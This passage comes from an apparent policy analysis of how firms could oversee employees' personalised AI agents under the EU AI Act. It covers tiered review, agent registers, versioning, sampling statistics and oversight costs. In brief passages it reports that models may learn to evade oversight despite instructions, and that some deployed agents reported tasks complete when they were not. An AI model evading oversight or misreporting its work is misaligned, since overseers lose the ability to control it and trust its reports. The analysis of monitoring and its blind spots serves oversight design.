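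The person's role can affect whether an exemption in Article 6(3) applies. A provider may exempt a system that performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a human has finished, detects patterns in past decisions or prepares for a later assessment. But the provider has to show that the task is that limited. No exemption is available for a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate characteristics such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Ranking applicants by their CVs seems almost always to fit that definition.

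The Commission's examples show how close together exempt and high-risk tasks can be in an ordinary office.

| What an employee's version does | Position in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Proposes interview times and sends reminders | Exempt |
| Organises information from CVs in a searchable database | Exempt |
| Writes a job description from tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has listed | Exempt |
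| Writes a job description and itself decides which qualifications are necessary | High-risk |
| Scores or ranks applicants | High-risk |
| Polishes the wording of a promotion report that a manager has finished | Exempt |
| Systematically evaluates colleagues' performance or behaviour | High-risk |
| Gives a worker feedback on completed sales and shows it to nobody else | Not high-risk |

An employee's use of the assistant could move from the third row to the fourth if she deleted a list of qualifications from her instructions and let the agent supply its own.

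A firm cannot avoid the high-risk class by dividing the work among several agents. When AI systems together materially influence a decision about an individual, the Commission classifies them as a single system, and it applies this to agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. For example, one employee's agent might extract qualifications from CVs, a second employee's agent might compare them with the job description, and a third might draft the invitations. The first agent might be exempt if it worked alone, but it loses the exemption because its output feeds the comparison. A procedural function keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed into outputs that materially influence the decision.

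Each of the three employees has an agent that looks harmless, but nobody is in charge of the high-risk system that the agents form together. The draft covers only classification, not who should oversee the combination. The firm would be wise to make one person responsible for the whole chain.

### Agents whose behaviour drifts

Anyone who opens the department head's instructions can read the line she added. The team leader never changed his instructions, but his agent started judging colleagues because of what had accumulated in its memory.

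Nannini and colleagues divide such changes into three kinds. The first is adaptation within the assessed design, such as choosing from a documented list of tools or looking up documents before answering. This is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it. The second is continued training on user data, which may be a substantial modification because it alters the model itself. The third and hardest kind is emergent drift, in which an agent combines its tools in ways nobody anticipated, extends its work beyond the documented uses, or slowly changes its behaviour through memory that persists between sessions.

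Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently be placed on the EU market. They argue that the provider of a high-risk system must be able to show that its behaviour remains within the limits of the conformity assessment. If nobody can detect or describe the drift, the provider cannot tell whether the system is still within them, and so fails the requirements on human oversight, logging, accuracy, robustness and monitoring after sale.

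They wrote this in April 2026, before the high-risk rules were postponed, so their conclusion is better read as describing the position from December 2027. Their reasoning is persuasive, but it depends heavily on the word "untraceably". They propose versioning the state of a running agent, as is done with software. The provider would save the agent's tools, memory and rules at defined intervals, compare its behaviour with the assessed baseline, and reassess it when the difference passes a set threshold.

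Suppose the firm's platform also saves a new version whenever the instructions, tools or memory change, and marks each output with the version that produced it. A reviewer could then run fifty old cases through the March and September versions of the team leader's assistant. Because the same language model can give different answers to the same question, the reviewer first runs the March version twice. If those two runs disagree on three cases, that is a rough measure of the ordinary variation. If March and September disagree on fifteen, the difference is probably not due to chance alone, and she can look through the new memories for the cause.

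A personalised agent with such records is traceable, so the argument doesn't rule it out. The argument does rule out high-risk use of an agent like the team leader's, because nobody records its open-ended memory.

Versioning still leaves some difficulties. If the vendor replaces the underlying model between March and September, the reviewer cannot tell whether the memory or the new model caused the difference, so the record must also include the model version. Monthly snapshots would miss a note the agent stored on the 3rd and deleted on the 20th. The reviewer also needs suitable test cases and a defensible threshold, and Nannini and colleagues concede that researchers have almost no validated methods for evaluating groups of interacting agents. Technical standards may eventually help, but by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk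 systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated that month.

### How tiered oversight would work

The firm cannot examine 2,000 employees' versions as carefully as it must examine the two personnel agents, and most of them don't need it. Tiered oversight applies Article 14's proportionality inside the company by matching the amount of human review to each version's risk. The following design is an inference from the Act and the proposals of Nannini and colleagues, and neither the Act nor the Commission's draft prescribes it.

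Oversight starts with a register of configurations. Each entry lists the owner, the purpose, the people the output could affect, the data and tools the agent can reach, what it may do without asking, and any other agents it exchanges information with. The entry also links to saved versions of the configuration. Without a record of which agents exchange information, the firm would not notice the three-agent hiring chain.

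The firm then sorts the entries into tiers by purpose, data access and freedom to act. Purpose sets the lowest tier an agent can have, and the other two can only move it up. An agent that plans meetings would normally be in the low tier. If it can also read the mailbox that receives job applications, it moves to the middle tier, even if its owner says she uses it only for her calendar.

| Tier | Example | Before use | During use |
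|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Ranking applicants in the general assistant | The platform prevents it and directs the employee to an assessed hiring tool | Checks for workarounds |
| High | An Annex III use that the firm has decided to allow | Full review of every new version | A named overseer, complete logs, and review of all outputs at first and samples later |
| Middle | Scheduling interviews, or sending messages that use personal data | A short check of purpose, permissions and links to other agents | Samples and automatic alerts |
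| Low | Summarising the owner's own meetings | Automatic entry in the register | Occasional checks that the use still matches the entry |

These tiers have no legal force. An agent that ranks applicants is high-risk under the Act whatever the firm calls it, and putting it in the high tier does not replace the conformity assessment or the other duties. Most companies will find it simplest to block Annex III uses in the general assistant, as long as the people who need those uses have another tool.

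Restrictions on an assistant should be enforced outside the model, for instance through the permissions that determine which mailbox it can open, rather than only through instructions to the model. Nannini and colleagues argue that a model may have learned to evade oversight in training, either from examples in its data or because evasion was rewarded, and that it may then do so even when its instructions forbid it. The platform, not the agent, should also produce the log. Nannini and colleagues cite research on deployed agents that reported a task as complete when the state of the underlying system contradicted this.

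For a new version in the high tier, the reviewer reads the instructions, examines the memory and permissions, and runs test cases. For a hiring agent, these could include pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name or age. The reviewer checks that the overseer can see why the agent reached a result and can stop the agent, and then approves only that version. The overseer then reviews every output for a while, and later only a sample.

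Some events should bring the version back for renewed review:

- the owner changes the instructions in a way that affects how the agent treats people;
- the agent gains a tool, a data source or permission to act without asking;
- the vendor replaces the underlying model;
- somebody connects the agent to another one or shares it with a new department;
- results on the test cases move further from the approved version than the threshold allows;
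- an affected person complains, or the owner leaves the firm.

Nannini and colleagues would grade oversight even more finely, for each individual action. Their scheme has four levels: the domain (such as personnel), the process, the type of decision and the individual action, which inherits the risks of the levels above. The platform would combine these risks with live information, such as the model's confidence, to determine who must review the action and when. Drafting a rejection might need only a later check, but sending it might need approval because it cannot be undone. The platform would pause only the steps that depend on that approval, so the agent could keep booking interview rooms while a manager considers the rejection. They say that no existing enforcement infrastructure grades oversight this way. For now, a company can sort versions into tiers and add special rules for a few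 irreversible actions.

### Microsoft's register of agents

Software for part of this design already exists. Employees can build their own agents for Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's workplace assistant. Microsoft describes these agents as custom versions that combine instructions, knowledge and skills for a specific task. Administrators have a central list, the Agent Registry, which distinguishes agents supplied by Microsoft and outside companies, agents that employees have created and shared, and agents that the organisation has approved and published. For shared agents, the details Microsoft mentions include the name, creator, creation date, host products and availability.

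According to Microsoft, agents are submitted and approved before they become generally available. The approval queue has separate categories for agents awaiting a first review, an update or activation, so an administrator can review a changed agent again. When publishing an agent, the administrator can choose which users receive it and which protection policies apply. An overview page shows 30 days of activity and flags pending requests, governance gaps and agents without owners. Microsoft says administrators can also use the registry to block an agent, delete it or assign it a new owner.

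This covers much of the administrative side of tiered oversight. But nobody can tell from an agent's name, creator and creation date whether it ranks applicants. The firm would have to record each agent's purpose and the people it affects, and assign it to a tier itself. The registry also has a separate category for agents that employees share themselves, which suggests that central approval may not reach every agent.

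Blocking also has limits. If an employee made the agent with Copilot's own building tools, a block also affects it in products such as Outlook and Teams. If she made it with SharePoint or Microsoft Foundry, two other Microsoft products, the block affects only its availability in Copilot Chat, according to Microsoft. The administrator would need to find out where else the agent runs before treating it as stopped.

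Some employees will use agents that never enter the registry. In May 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced tools to find agents running locally on Windows computers, starting with one called OpenClaw, and to block common ways of running it. The tools were then open to customers in an early-access programme, and Microsoft planned to add other widely used agents. Such tools will still miss agents that they do not yet recognise or that employees run on their own phones.

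### Review that tapers off

A prescription-renewal pilot in the US state of Utah is a public example of human review that covers every decision at first and only a sample later. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes the pilot, in which the health technology company Doctronic uses AI to automate routine renewals. In the first of three phases, a physician reviews the renewals for the first 250 patients before they go to a pharmacy. Healthesystems, a US pharmacy benefits company, reports that for the next 1,000 patients, licensed reviewers check every decision afterwards. Doctronic must also send the state a monthly report comparing the system's decisions with the physician's. According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a note by the law firm Dinsmore, reviewers will eventually check a random sample of about 10% of prescriptions.

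The Utah Department of Commerce's April 2026 letter, *Medical Board Doctronic Response*, confirms that the pilot was still in its first phase, with a licensed physician reviewing every refill. KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reports that the state's medical licensing board had asked for a suspension out of concern for patients, and that the department declined. The pilot is therefore a model for writing a taper into an agreement, but it provides no evidence yet of how errors change once physicians check less.

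Accounts of the pilot also differ on what the number 250 refers to. Healthesystems says it means patients, the pharmacists' trade magazine Drug Topics (2026) says requests, and Dinsmore says renewals for each class of drug. The engineering firm would also have to decide what to count. If it started sampling after 250 correct outputs from all its agents together, an agent built yesterday would skip full review because other people's agents had done well. In the high tier, the count should start again for each version that behaves differently.

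The pilot also blocks some uses outright. The AI may not handle controlled substances or write new prescriptions, however well it does on renewals.

### Rules written before the agent acts

Samples and renewed reviews find problems after an agent has started work. The anticipatory oversight that Baum and colleagues proposed in September 2026 begins earlier, when the person in charge writes the agent's rules. At the engineering firm, these rules could connect the tiers by setting out when an agent must hand a matter back to that person. For example, a low-tier agent might have to stop and hand over any task that involves assessing a named person.

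Baum and colleagues draw on engineer Thomas Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, in which a supervisor has five jobs: planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the outcome. Monitoring is the hardest to do well for long, because attention drifts and anomalies start to look familiar. It also becomes less feasible as the machine does more alone. Supervisors therefore have to shift their effort to planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards.

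Baum and colleagues want the wider reasons behind a task written down as well, because an AI agent lacks the professional background of an experienced human assistant. A manager can leave a lot unsaid with a human assistant, who knows that a note about a missed deadline does not belong in an appraisal without some context, and who can ask if she is unsure. The team leader would have to tell his agent that it summarises messages to keep the project on schedule, and that it must not use them to compare colleagues.

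A standard from the philosophy of human control suggests a practical test. Under this standard, a system tracks a reason if changing the reason would change the system's behavior. A reviewer could remove the rule about colleagues from a copy of the agent and rerun the same test cases. If the results stay the same, she has no evidence yet that the rule works, because it may have no effect or the cases may not test it.

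Their four types of failure help identify the cause when something goes wrong. The team leader may have forgotten to write the rule (a failure of specification), or the agent's settings may not express what he meant (translation). The agent may have broken a clear rule (compliance), or nobody may have noticed a problem recorded in the log (inspection). Each needs a different remedy, often from a different person.

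The firm would probably need to set rules for every assistant and let each employee add their own within those limits. Since a model may not follow its instructions, the firm should enforce its most important rules through permissions rather than instructions alone.

### False descriptions and private memories

Tiered oversight relies on employees to describe what their agents are for, and some descriptions will be wrong. The department head registered her agent as a mail sorter, which was true at the time. Another employee might choose a description that sounds harmless to avoid a full review, which takes two weeks.

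This weakness is serious if the declared purpose alone decides the tier, but less so if the platform also sorts agents by observable facts. An agent with access to the applicants' mailbox goes up a tier whatever purpose its owner declared, and regular checks can compare logged actions with the register. The firm should also avoid encouraging the use it prohibits. By analogy with paragraph 12, a rule against ranking applicants would carry little weight if the personnel department circulated a template for ranking them.

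Some misuse would still go undetected, because an employee can paste ten CVs into an ordinary chat without building an agent or connecting a mailbox. The firm would have to examine the content of conversations to detect this, and stricter checks may drive employees to tools it cannot monitor. Quick decisions and a good approved hiring tool would probably prevent more of this misuse than another warning would.

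The second objection concerns examining content and is harder to answer. An agent's instructions and memory can contain a colleague's illness, a complaint about a manager or an employee's plans to leave. A reviewer who reads everything learns a lot about the workforce, and employees who know this may stop writing down information that would help an overseer.

The review can itself become a high-risk use. Under the European Commission's draft, an AI system that monitors or evaluates workers' behaviour falls within Annex III, and behaviour can include following workplace rules. Software that uses AI to scan employees' agents and report violations to managers could therefore need a conformity assessment. The Commission would exclude systems that an employer uses only to meet external legal obligations, which might cover a scan run only to comply with the AI Act. This reading is untested, and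 the exclusion would no longer apply if a manager used the results in an appraisal. Systems that flag problems only to the workers concerned also fall outside this Annex III category, if they help them do their jobs and are not designed to push them to produce more.

An automatic check could first warn an employee that her agent seems to be ranking people and let her correct or register it. For low-tier agents, the firm could check permissions without reading the instructions or memory. Human reviewers would read those only for high-tier agents or after a specific alert, and the platform would log whose memory they opened. The firm should tell employees all this before they start, and data protection law applies in any case.

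In the high tier, however, memory that affects a decision about another person cannot remain private. Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to interpret the agent's output, and an overseer cannot interpret a ranking of applicants without seeing what the agent has stored about them. The firm can limit the intrusion by giving agents used for such decisions a separate memory that starts empty and holds only material for that task. Employees could then keep their general assistant's memory private, but they could not use that assistant to judge applicants or colleagues.

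## The cost of oversight when every configuration is counted

Keeping registers, saving versions and sampling outputs all take staff time, and an employer will want to know how much before it lets everyone configure their own system. The official estimates of the AI Act's costs don't show this, because they are based on the value of AI and not on the number of configurations. They do help to separate an employer's or vendor's one-off costs from those that grow with use.

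### What the official figures cover

Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, estimated for the European Commission what an average company would spend on five requirements for high-risk AI. Their total is €29,277 a year for each "AI unit". Human oversight makes up €7,764 of it:

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
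|---|---|---|
| Dedicated staff | A tenth of an experienced data scientist's time | €6,400 |
| Software | Upgrades, for example to detect anomalies | €500 |
| Administrative work | 27 hours at €32 an hour, 8 of them for staff training | €864 |

Oversight could mean approving every output, checking outputs afterwards, monitoring the system live or limiting it at the design stage, and they did not know which of these would count as meaningful or how many systems would need a redesign. So they assumed that a tenth of one post would be enough for oversight. Their calculation does not include the number of outputs that somebody has to check.

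An AI unit is €170,000 worth of AI, so a system that costs €340,000 counts as two units. In an example from Renda and colleagues, a developer sells one system to three customers for €50,000 each. The system goes through the compliance process only once, because the developer is the one who must submit it. If 1,000 recruiters used a tool worth €170,000 in total, the same method would give a total human oversight cost of €7,764, or less than €8 per recruiter.

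Multiplying €7,764 by 1,000 users instead gives €7.8 million. This counts the cost of the same stop button and the same reading of the rules a thousand times. Doing so could be justified only if each recruiter's version were legally a separate system, which it normally isn't while the settings stay within a range the vendor has assessed. Even then, the total would probably be too high, because much of the work on the first version would carry over to the others.

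But €8 per recruiter is also an unrealistic budget. The study does not distinguish companies that develop AI from companies that use it, and its costs rise with the price of a system, regardless of how much people use it. If a full-time employee works 1,600 hours a year, a tenth of a post is 160 hours, enough for 3,200 reviews of three minutes each. The estimate would be the same whether a tool made 5,000 recommendations a year or five million. The study also assumes a single wage of €32 an hour, but an overseer with medical or legal training would cost much more.

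*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats two larger figures that often appear in discussions of the Act, saying that compliance could cost up to €400,000 and add up to 17% to development costs. The 17% is €29,277 as a share of €170,000. CEPS (2021), the Brussels think tank whose researcher led the study, clarified that this percentage applies in full only to high-risk systems of companies that do not yet meet any of the requirements. The €400,000 probably comes from the cost of a quality management system, which is a company's documented procedures for meeting the rules. CEPS estimates that such a system costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain, so the upper setup figure plus one year's maintenance is about €401,000. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left this cost out of the official impact assessment because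 most companies that make AI already have such a system. The cost covers a company's procedures and does not increase with each user.

A different range, €23,850 to €40,400 per system, resurfaced in October 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes it to the Commission but names no document. Mills says it applies to systems already subject to product-safety and quality-management rules, and that other systems cost more. The article gives no breakdown, so the share for human oversight is unclear. The range also differs from the Commission's own figures. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal to amend the Act, the 2021 impact assessment put the theoretical maximum at about €10,000 for companies that follow standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verifying some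 systems.

### A cost formula with four parts

An employer can get closer to its own costs by adding up four kinds of work. The formula below is an inference from the duties in Articles 14 and 26, not an official method:

annual cost = D + (K × A) + (N × s × t × w) + (M × R)

- D is the yearly cost of the common design, including the interface for overseers, the stop function, the logs and basic training.
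- K is the number of configurations that behave differently, and A is the cost of assessing one of them.
- N is the number of outputs in a year, s the share that a person reviews, t the hours per review and w the cost of an hour.
- M is the number of changes in a year that call for a renewed review, and R is the cost of one such review.

The vendor pays most of D and recovers it through the price. If each user has one configuration, K is at most the number of users. It is often much smaller, because two recruiters with the same weights share a configuration and changing the display language doesn't create a new one. If the vendor has assessed a range of settings in advance, as some makers of medical software do, part of K × A becomes part of D and is shared by all customers. An employer with tiered oversight would calculate the third part separately for each tier, because s differs between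 tiers.

### A thousand recruiters

Suppose a staffing agency has 1,000 recruiters, who each configure a ranking tool differently. Each version makes 20 consequential recommendations a day to shortlist or reject an applicant, 220 days a year. Reviewing one recommendation takes three minutes, and an overseer works 1,600 hours a year. These figures are illustrative assumptions.

1,000 × 20 × 220 = 4,400,000 outputs a year

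4,400,000 × 3 minutes = 220,000 hours

220,000 ÷ 1,600 = 137.5 overseers

Renda and colleagues put the cost of a tenth of a post at €6,400, which implies €64,000 for a full post, or €40 an hour here. Reviewing everything would cost €8.8 million a year, or €8,800 per recruiter. Reviewing a 5% sample would take 11,000 hours, require about seven overseers and cost €440,000.

Three minutes is probably tight for someone who also has to look up the recruiter's weights. The number of overseers changes in proportion:

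| Time per review | All outputs | 5% sample | 1% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 45.8 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 minutes | 137.5 | 6.9 | 1.4 |
| 10 minutes | 458.3 | 22.9 | 4.6 |

If the agency spreads the 5% sample evenly, an overseer checks one output per recruiter per day. The value of these checks depends on how likely they are to find a fault.

### Why variety matters more than volume

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer et al., 2023) argues that AI systems often produce too many outcomes for people to evaluate each one, so oversight has to rely on representative samples. It adds that rare faults are hard to find even in such a sample, and that human oversight is useful only for problems that systematically lead to bad outcomes, and only if somebody notices the pattern.

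The difficulty can be calculated. Suppose a fault spoils a share f of all outputs and an overseer always recognises a spoiled output. One output picked at random is sound with probability 1 − f, and n independent picks are all sound with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding the fault at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^n

An overseer needs 299 reviews to be 95% sure of finding a fault that affects 1% of outputs. A fault that affects 5% of outputs takes 59 reviews, and one that affects 0.1% takes 2,995. Dividing 3 by the fault rate gives a good approximation of the number of reviews needed.

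The number of outputs hardly affects how many reviews are needed, as long as there are many more outputs than reviews. If all recruiters use the same configuration, the system needs 299 reviews, about 15 hours of work, whether there are 1,000 recruiters or 100,000. But if 1,000 recruiters each had their own configuration and these had nothing in common, a clean result for one would provide no evidence about the others, so each would need its own 299 reviews. That would be 299,000 reviews in total, enough work for more than nine overseers. If the configurations fall into 12 groups and those within each group have the same faults, 3,588 reviews are enough, which one overseer could do in about five weeks.

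The even 5% sample gives each configuration 220 reviews a year, and so an 89% chance of catching a 1% fault. But finding the fault takes 100 reviews on average, which is more than five months at one review a day. By then the recruiter's version has made about 2,000 recommendations, some 20 of them faulty. Kretschmer and colleagues warn that in some applications human oversight detects a problem too late to prevent its effects.

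The 95% chance of detection also applies to each configuration separately. If each of the 1,000 configurations had its own 1% fault, 299 reviews per configuration would miss about 50 of those faults. To be 95% sure of missing none, the agency would need 983 reviews per configuration, which would take about 31 overseers.

### Grouping similar configurations

The saving from using 12 groups depends on the configurations in each group sharing their faults. An average group has about 83 configurations. If only one of them has a fault in 1% of its outputs, the group's 299 reviews will include three or four of that configuration's outputs, and the chance of finding the fault is about 3.5%. If that configuration gets every output wrong, the chance is about 97%. Group samples are good at finding shared faults and frequent faults in a single configuration, but will nearly always miss an occasional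 fault in one recruiter's version.

A compromise is to review 20 outputs from every configuration. This takes 20,000 reviews or 1,000 hours, less than two thirds of one overseer's year, and costs €40,000. The same reviews serve three purposes at once:

| Where the fault occurs | Relevant reviews | Smallest fault rate found with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| In one configuration | 20 | 14% |
| Throughout a group of 83 | 1,660 | 0.18% |
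| In all 1,000 configurations | 20,000 | 0.015% |

The agency would probably still miss a configuration that goes wrong one time in fifty. It could add reviews for the configurations that differ most from the default, where such faults seem most likely.

The agency should group versions by whatever can cause a fault, such as a shared instruction template, shared data sources or similar weights. A department is a poor basis for a group if its members have set up their tools differently. The agency can test a group by running the same hundred old applications through several of its versions. If their shortlists differ widely, it should split the group. A version with a long memory of its own may not belong in any group.

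### When users change their settings every month

Now suppose that each recruiter reconfigures the tool every month, and that each new version may have entirely new faults. Each version then produces only about 367 outputs before the next one replaces it. Requiring 299 reviews per version would mean almost 3.6 million reviews a year, which would take 112 overseers.

This overstates the burden, because the formula assumes a practically unlimited supply of outputs. Someone who has checked 200 of 367 has already seen more than half of everything the version did. If N outputs include F faulty ones, the chance that n reviews miss them all is a product of F factors:

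(N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − F + 1)/(N − F + 1)

If at least 1% of 367 outputs are faulty, at least four are. With N = 367 and F = 4, the product first falls below 5% at n = 193. For 1,000 recruiters over 12 months, that comes to about 2.3 million reviews, which would require 72 overseers. The correction matters little for a configuration that stays unchanged all year, lowering the number of reviews from 299 to 289.

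| What the agency treats as separate | Reviews per year | Overseers |
|---|---|---|
| One common system | 299 | 0.01 |
| 12 groups | 3,588 | 0.1 |
| 12 groups, all changing monthly | 43,056 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 unrelated configurations | 299,000 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 unrelated configurations, all changing monthly | 2,316,000 | 72.4 |
| Every output | 4,400,000 | 137.5 |

When recruiters change their settings daily, sampling barely reduces the number of reviews. If a version makes 20 recommendations and one is faulty, an overseer must review 19 of them to have a 95% chance of finding the faulty one. Limiting recruiters to one settings change per quarter would reduce the number of overseers needed from 72 to about 33.

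The agency could also replay old cases through each new version before it goes live, as the engineering firm's reviewer did. If the new version and the previous one disagree on 5% of 299 old applications, an overseer has 15 cases to read per version. That makes 180,000 cases a year, which would take between five and six overseers instead of 72. The comparison can't reveal a fault that both versions share, and it may miss one that appears only with new kinds of applicants, so the agency would still need some samples from live use. It would also have to store as many as 12,000 versions a year. Renda and colleagues report that respondents to a Commission consultation raised this problem in 2020, in relation to whether companies must be able to reproduce results from systems that change at short intervals.

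Not every change needs a new review, either. Under EU medical device law, outside inspection bodies check manufacturers on a fixed schedule. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Cost-savings* (2025) criticises this approach because audits take place every year regardless of a manufacturer's risk or record, and certificate renewals create peaks of administrative work. It also criticises the lack of agreed criteria for a "substantial" change to a device. A staffing agency that reviewed every version on the first of the month could expect similar peaks. It would do better to tie reviews to specific events, as tiered oversight does. One such event would be a change that alters the shortlist for more than a few of the old applications.

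### Faults that reviewers miss

These numbers hold only if an overseer recognises every faulty output. If overseers recognise only half, they will notice a 1% fault in just 0.5% of outputs, and finding it takes 598 reviews instead of 299. Finding a systematic fault takes fewer readings if one person reads more outputs than if two people read each output. Two readers who each catch half of the faulty outputs will together catch three quarters if their mistakes are independent, so they would both have to read 398 outputs, a total of 796 readings. A second reader makes more sense where a single mistake does serious harm, as with the biometric identifications that Article 14 requires two people to verify.

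Reading more outputs doesn't help if nobody can see the fault in a single one. The moderate racial bias that participants copied in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment was such a fault, and the agency has to look for it by comparing shortlisting rates across groups. If a version shortlists 50% of one group of applicants and 40% of another equally qualified group, the agency needs about 390 decisions from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A computer can count these decisions, so the check adds little to the overseers' hours.

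Heavy workloads can make reviewers even less careful. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded model answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. An overseer who does the same replaces the human check with a second automated one. The agency could measure its overseers' attention by slipping outputs it knows are faulty into the sample and counting how many they catch. This would also give it a measured recognition rate to use in place of the assumed one.

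Faults also tend to cluster. A version may go wrong only with applicants who have gaps in their careers, or only after the recruiter has added a note to its memory. Twenty reviews from a single Monday may then provide no more information than two or three independent ones, so the sample should cover different weeks and kinds of applicants. Overlap between configurations, however, reduces the work of oversight. If 40 recruiters copied a colleague's instructions, an overseer who finds the fault in one version can correct all 40. All 1,000 versions also share a model, so treating them as unrelated is close to a worst case.

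### What automated screening does to the sample

Most employers will probably use software to select the outputs that a person should read. Suppose 1% of the agency's outputs are faulty, and the software flags 2% of all outputs, including 60% of the faulty ones.

It would flag 88,000 outputs a year, of which 26,400 (30%) would be faulty. Overseers could read all the flagged outputs in 4,400 hours, which is fewer than three posts. For correcting individual decisions, this is much better than a random sample of the same size, which would contain only 880 faulty outputs.

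But the remaining 4.3 million outputs would still include 17,600 faulty ones. Their fault rate is about 0.4%, so an overseer would need 733 random reviews, not 299, to be 95% sure of finding at least one. If the agency stopped taking random samples, it would never see the kinds of fault that the software overlooks. The outputs that overseers read would also misrepresent the system, because 30% of them would be faulty, compared with 1% of all outputs. The agency therefore needs to review both flagged and random outputs, and it should record which is which.

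### What companies have reported so far

There is little evidence yet of what companies spend on oversight. In November 2025 the European Commission wrote that there were no reliable calculations of compliance costs, because most of the Act did not yet apply. It had surveyed companies that had pledged to meet some requirements early, and received 44 responses. The Commission asked how much more compliance would cost without harmonised technical standards, and calculated an average increase of 34%. The published breakdown of answers gives that average if the 40% of respondents who gave no figure are counted as expecting no increase. Without them, the average would be about 57%.

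The survey also covered the general duty to train staff in AI, which legislators have since softened. About 36% of respondents put the additional cost at up to €10,000 a year, and 17% put it at between €10,000 and €50,000. Large companies were overrepresented in the survey. The Commission assumed an average cost of no more than €1,000. None of these figures measures how many people a company assigns to oversee a high-risk system.

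In the same document, the Commission forecasts that national authorities would need at least 117 full-time staff to supervise certain AI systems built on general-purpose models, whereas its own AI Office could do the work with 55. Supervising companies is a different job from checking recommendations about applicants, but the same reasoning applies to a central review team within a company, which can examine a shared model once instead of having every department do so.

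McClune reports that some companies that dismissed experienced staff when they adopted AI have since hired them back as contractors, often at higher rates, to supervise the software that replaced them. An agency that has dismissed its most experienced recruiters may therefore pay well over €40 an hour for people who can judge a shortlist.

Before letting all 1,000 recruiters configure the tool, the agency could run a three-month pilot with fifty of them. It would measure how long a proper review takes, how often outputs are faulty, what share of planted faults the overseers catch and how many of the fifty versions lead to different shortlists. The last number is likely to affect the budget most. The agency can plan oversight by group if the recruiters use only four or five recognisably different versions, but if all fifty differ, it should narrow the settings before hiring more overseers.

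## Personal agents that ask their own user for approval

An employer could leave oversight to the people who configured the agents. Each user would then approve or refuse the actions her own agent proposes. Many personal agents already work this way. This is the cheapest design to introduce, because the employer doesn't have to pay a separate review team.

A hypothetical user, Clara, has a personal agent with access to her mailbox, calendar and documents. She is looking for a nanny and has told the agent to prefer applicants who live nearby and have no children. The agent reads the applications, ranks them and drafts the replies.

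### How an agent pauses for permission

Before an agent opens a file, runs a command or sends a message, the software around the model checks the action against a set of permissions. Permitted actions go ahead, and anything else waits for the user's approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the default settings of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex may read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run commands inside a closed-off area called the sandbox. It has to stop and ask before doing anything else, often for something as ordinary as a network request.

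The user then sees a prompt with the proposed action and can typically allow it once, refuse it, or turn off prompts for actions of that kind. Clara might see a prompt to send 14 replies. Unless it also shows who gets a rejection and why, she is approving only the sending, not the choice of whom to reject. The ranking may never trigger a prompt, because the agent already has permission to read her mail and compare applications. Permission boundaries work reasonably well against deleted files and leaked passwords, but they are poorly suited to preventing unfair treatment, which Article 14 also covers because it protects fundamental rights.

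Standing permissions let the agent repeat a kind of action without asking, so it pauses less often. A narrow permission might cover a single folder. One that allows any program written in Python is almost unlimited, because such a program can do nearly anything the user could do on the computer.

Some vendors now put an automated reviewer, a separate AI model, between the agent and the user. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and the other 720 would have interrupted someone. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, so only three actions reached a person. Gomes and McPeak report similar results for the code editor Cursor in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and about 7% of chats contain at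 least one interruption.

### Who owes what when the use is private

If Clara is hiring for her own household, she probably has no oversight duty under the AI Act. The Act excludes personal, non-professional use from its definition of a deployer, and Article 2(10) repeats the exclusion. The European Commission explains the exclusion in its February 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices, which are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes on its web page *Prohibited practices*.

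According to the guidelines, an activity is exempt only if it is both personal and non-professional. Someone who runs facial recognition at her own front door is exempt, even if she has to pass footage to the police. A freelancer, journalist or doctor who uses such a system for work is not exempt, and neither is anyone who regularly earns money from the activity. Criminal activity never counts as purely personal. The guidelines don't discuss people who employ someone at home, so Clara's exemption is an inference. If she ran a small nursery and used the same agent to hire its staff, she would be a deployer.

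The difference affects what applicants must be told. Under Article 26, a deployer that uses a high-risk system listed in Annex III to make or assist decisions about people must tell those people that it is doing so. The nursery would therefore have to tell its applicants about the agent, but nobody would have to tell the nanny applicants, at least under this article.

The exclusion doesn't reduce the provider's obligations. The Commission gives the example of an emotion recognition system for purely private use, which an autistic person might use to read other people's expressions. The system remains high-risk and must comply fully with the Act, although its user has no deployer's duties. The provider therefore cannot leave part of the oversight to a trained employee of the customer, as Article 14 otherwise allows, because there is no such employee. It has to build all the oversight measures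 into the product, in a form that an untrained person can use.

The exclusion also has a gap, because it covers only the obligations of deployers. Under Article 25, any "other third-party" can become a provider by giving a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose. On a literal reading, Clara could become the provider of a recruitment system by writing one instruction. No reasonable authority would require a conformity assessment from a parent, but the wording does not expressly rule it out.

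### Whether an employee can be her own agent's overseer

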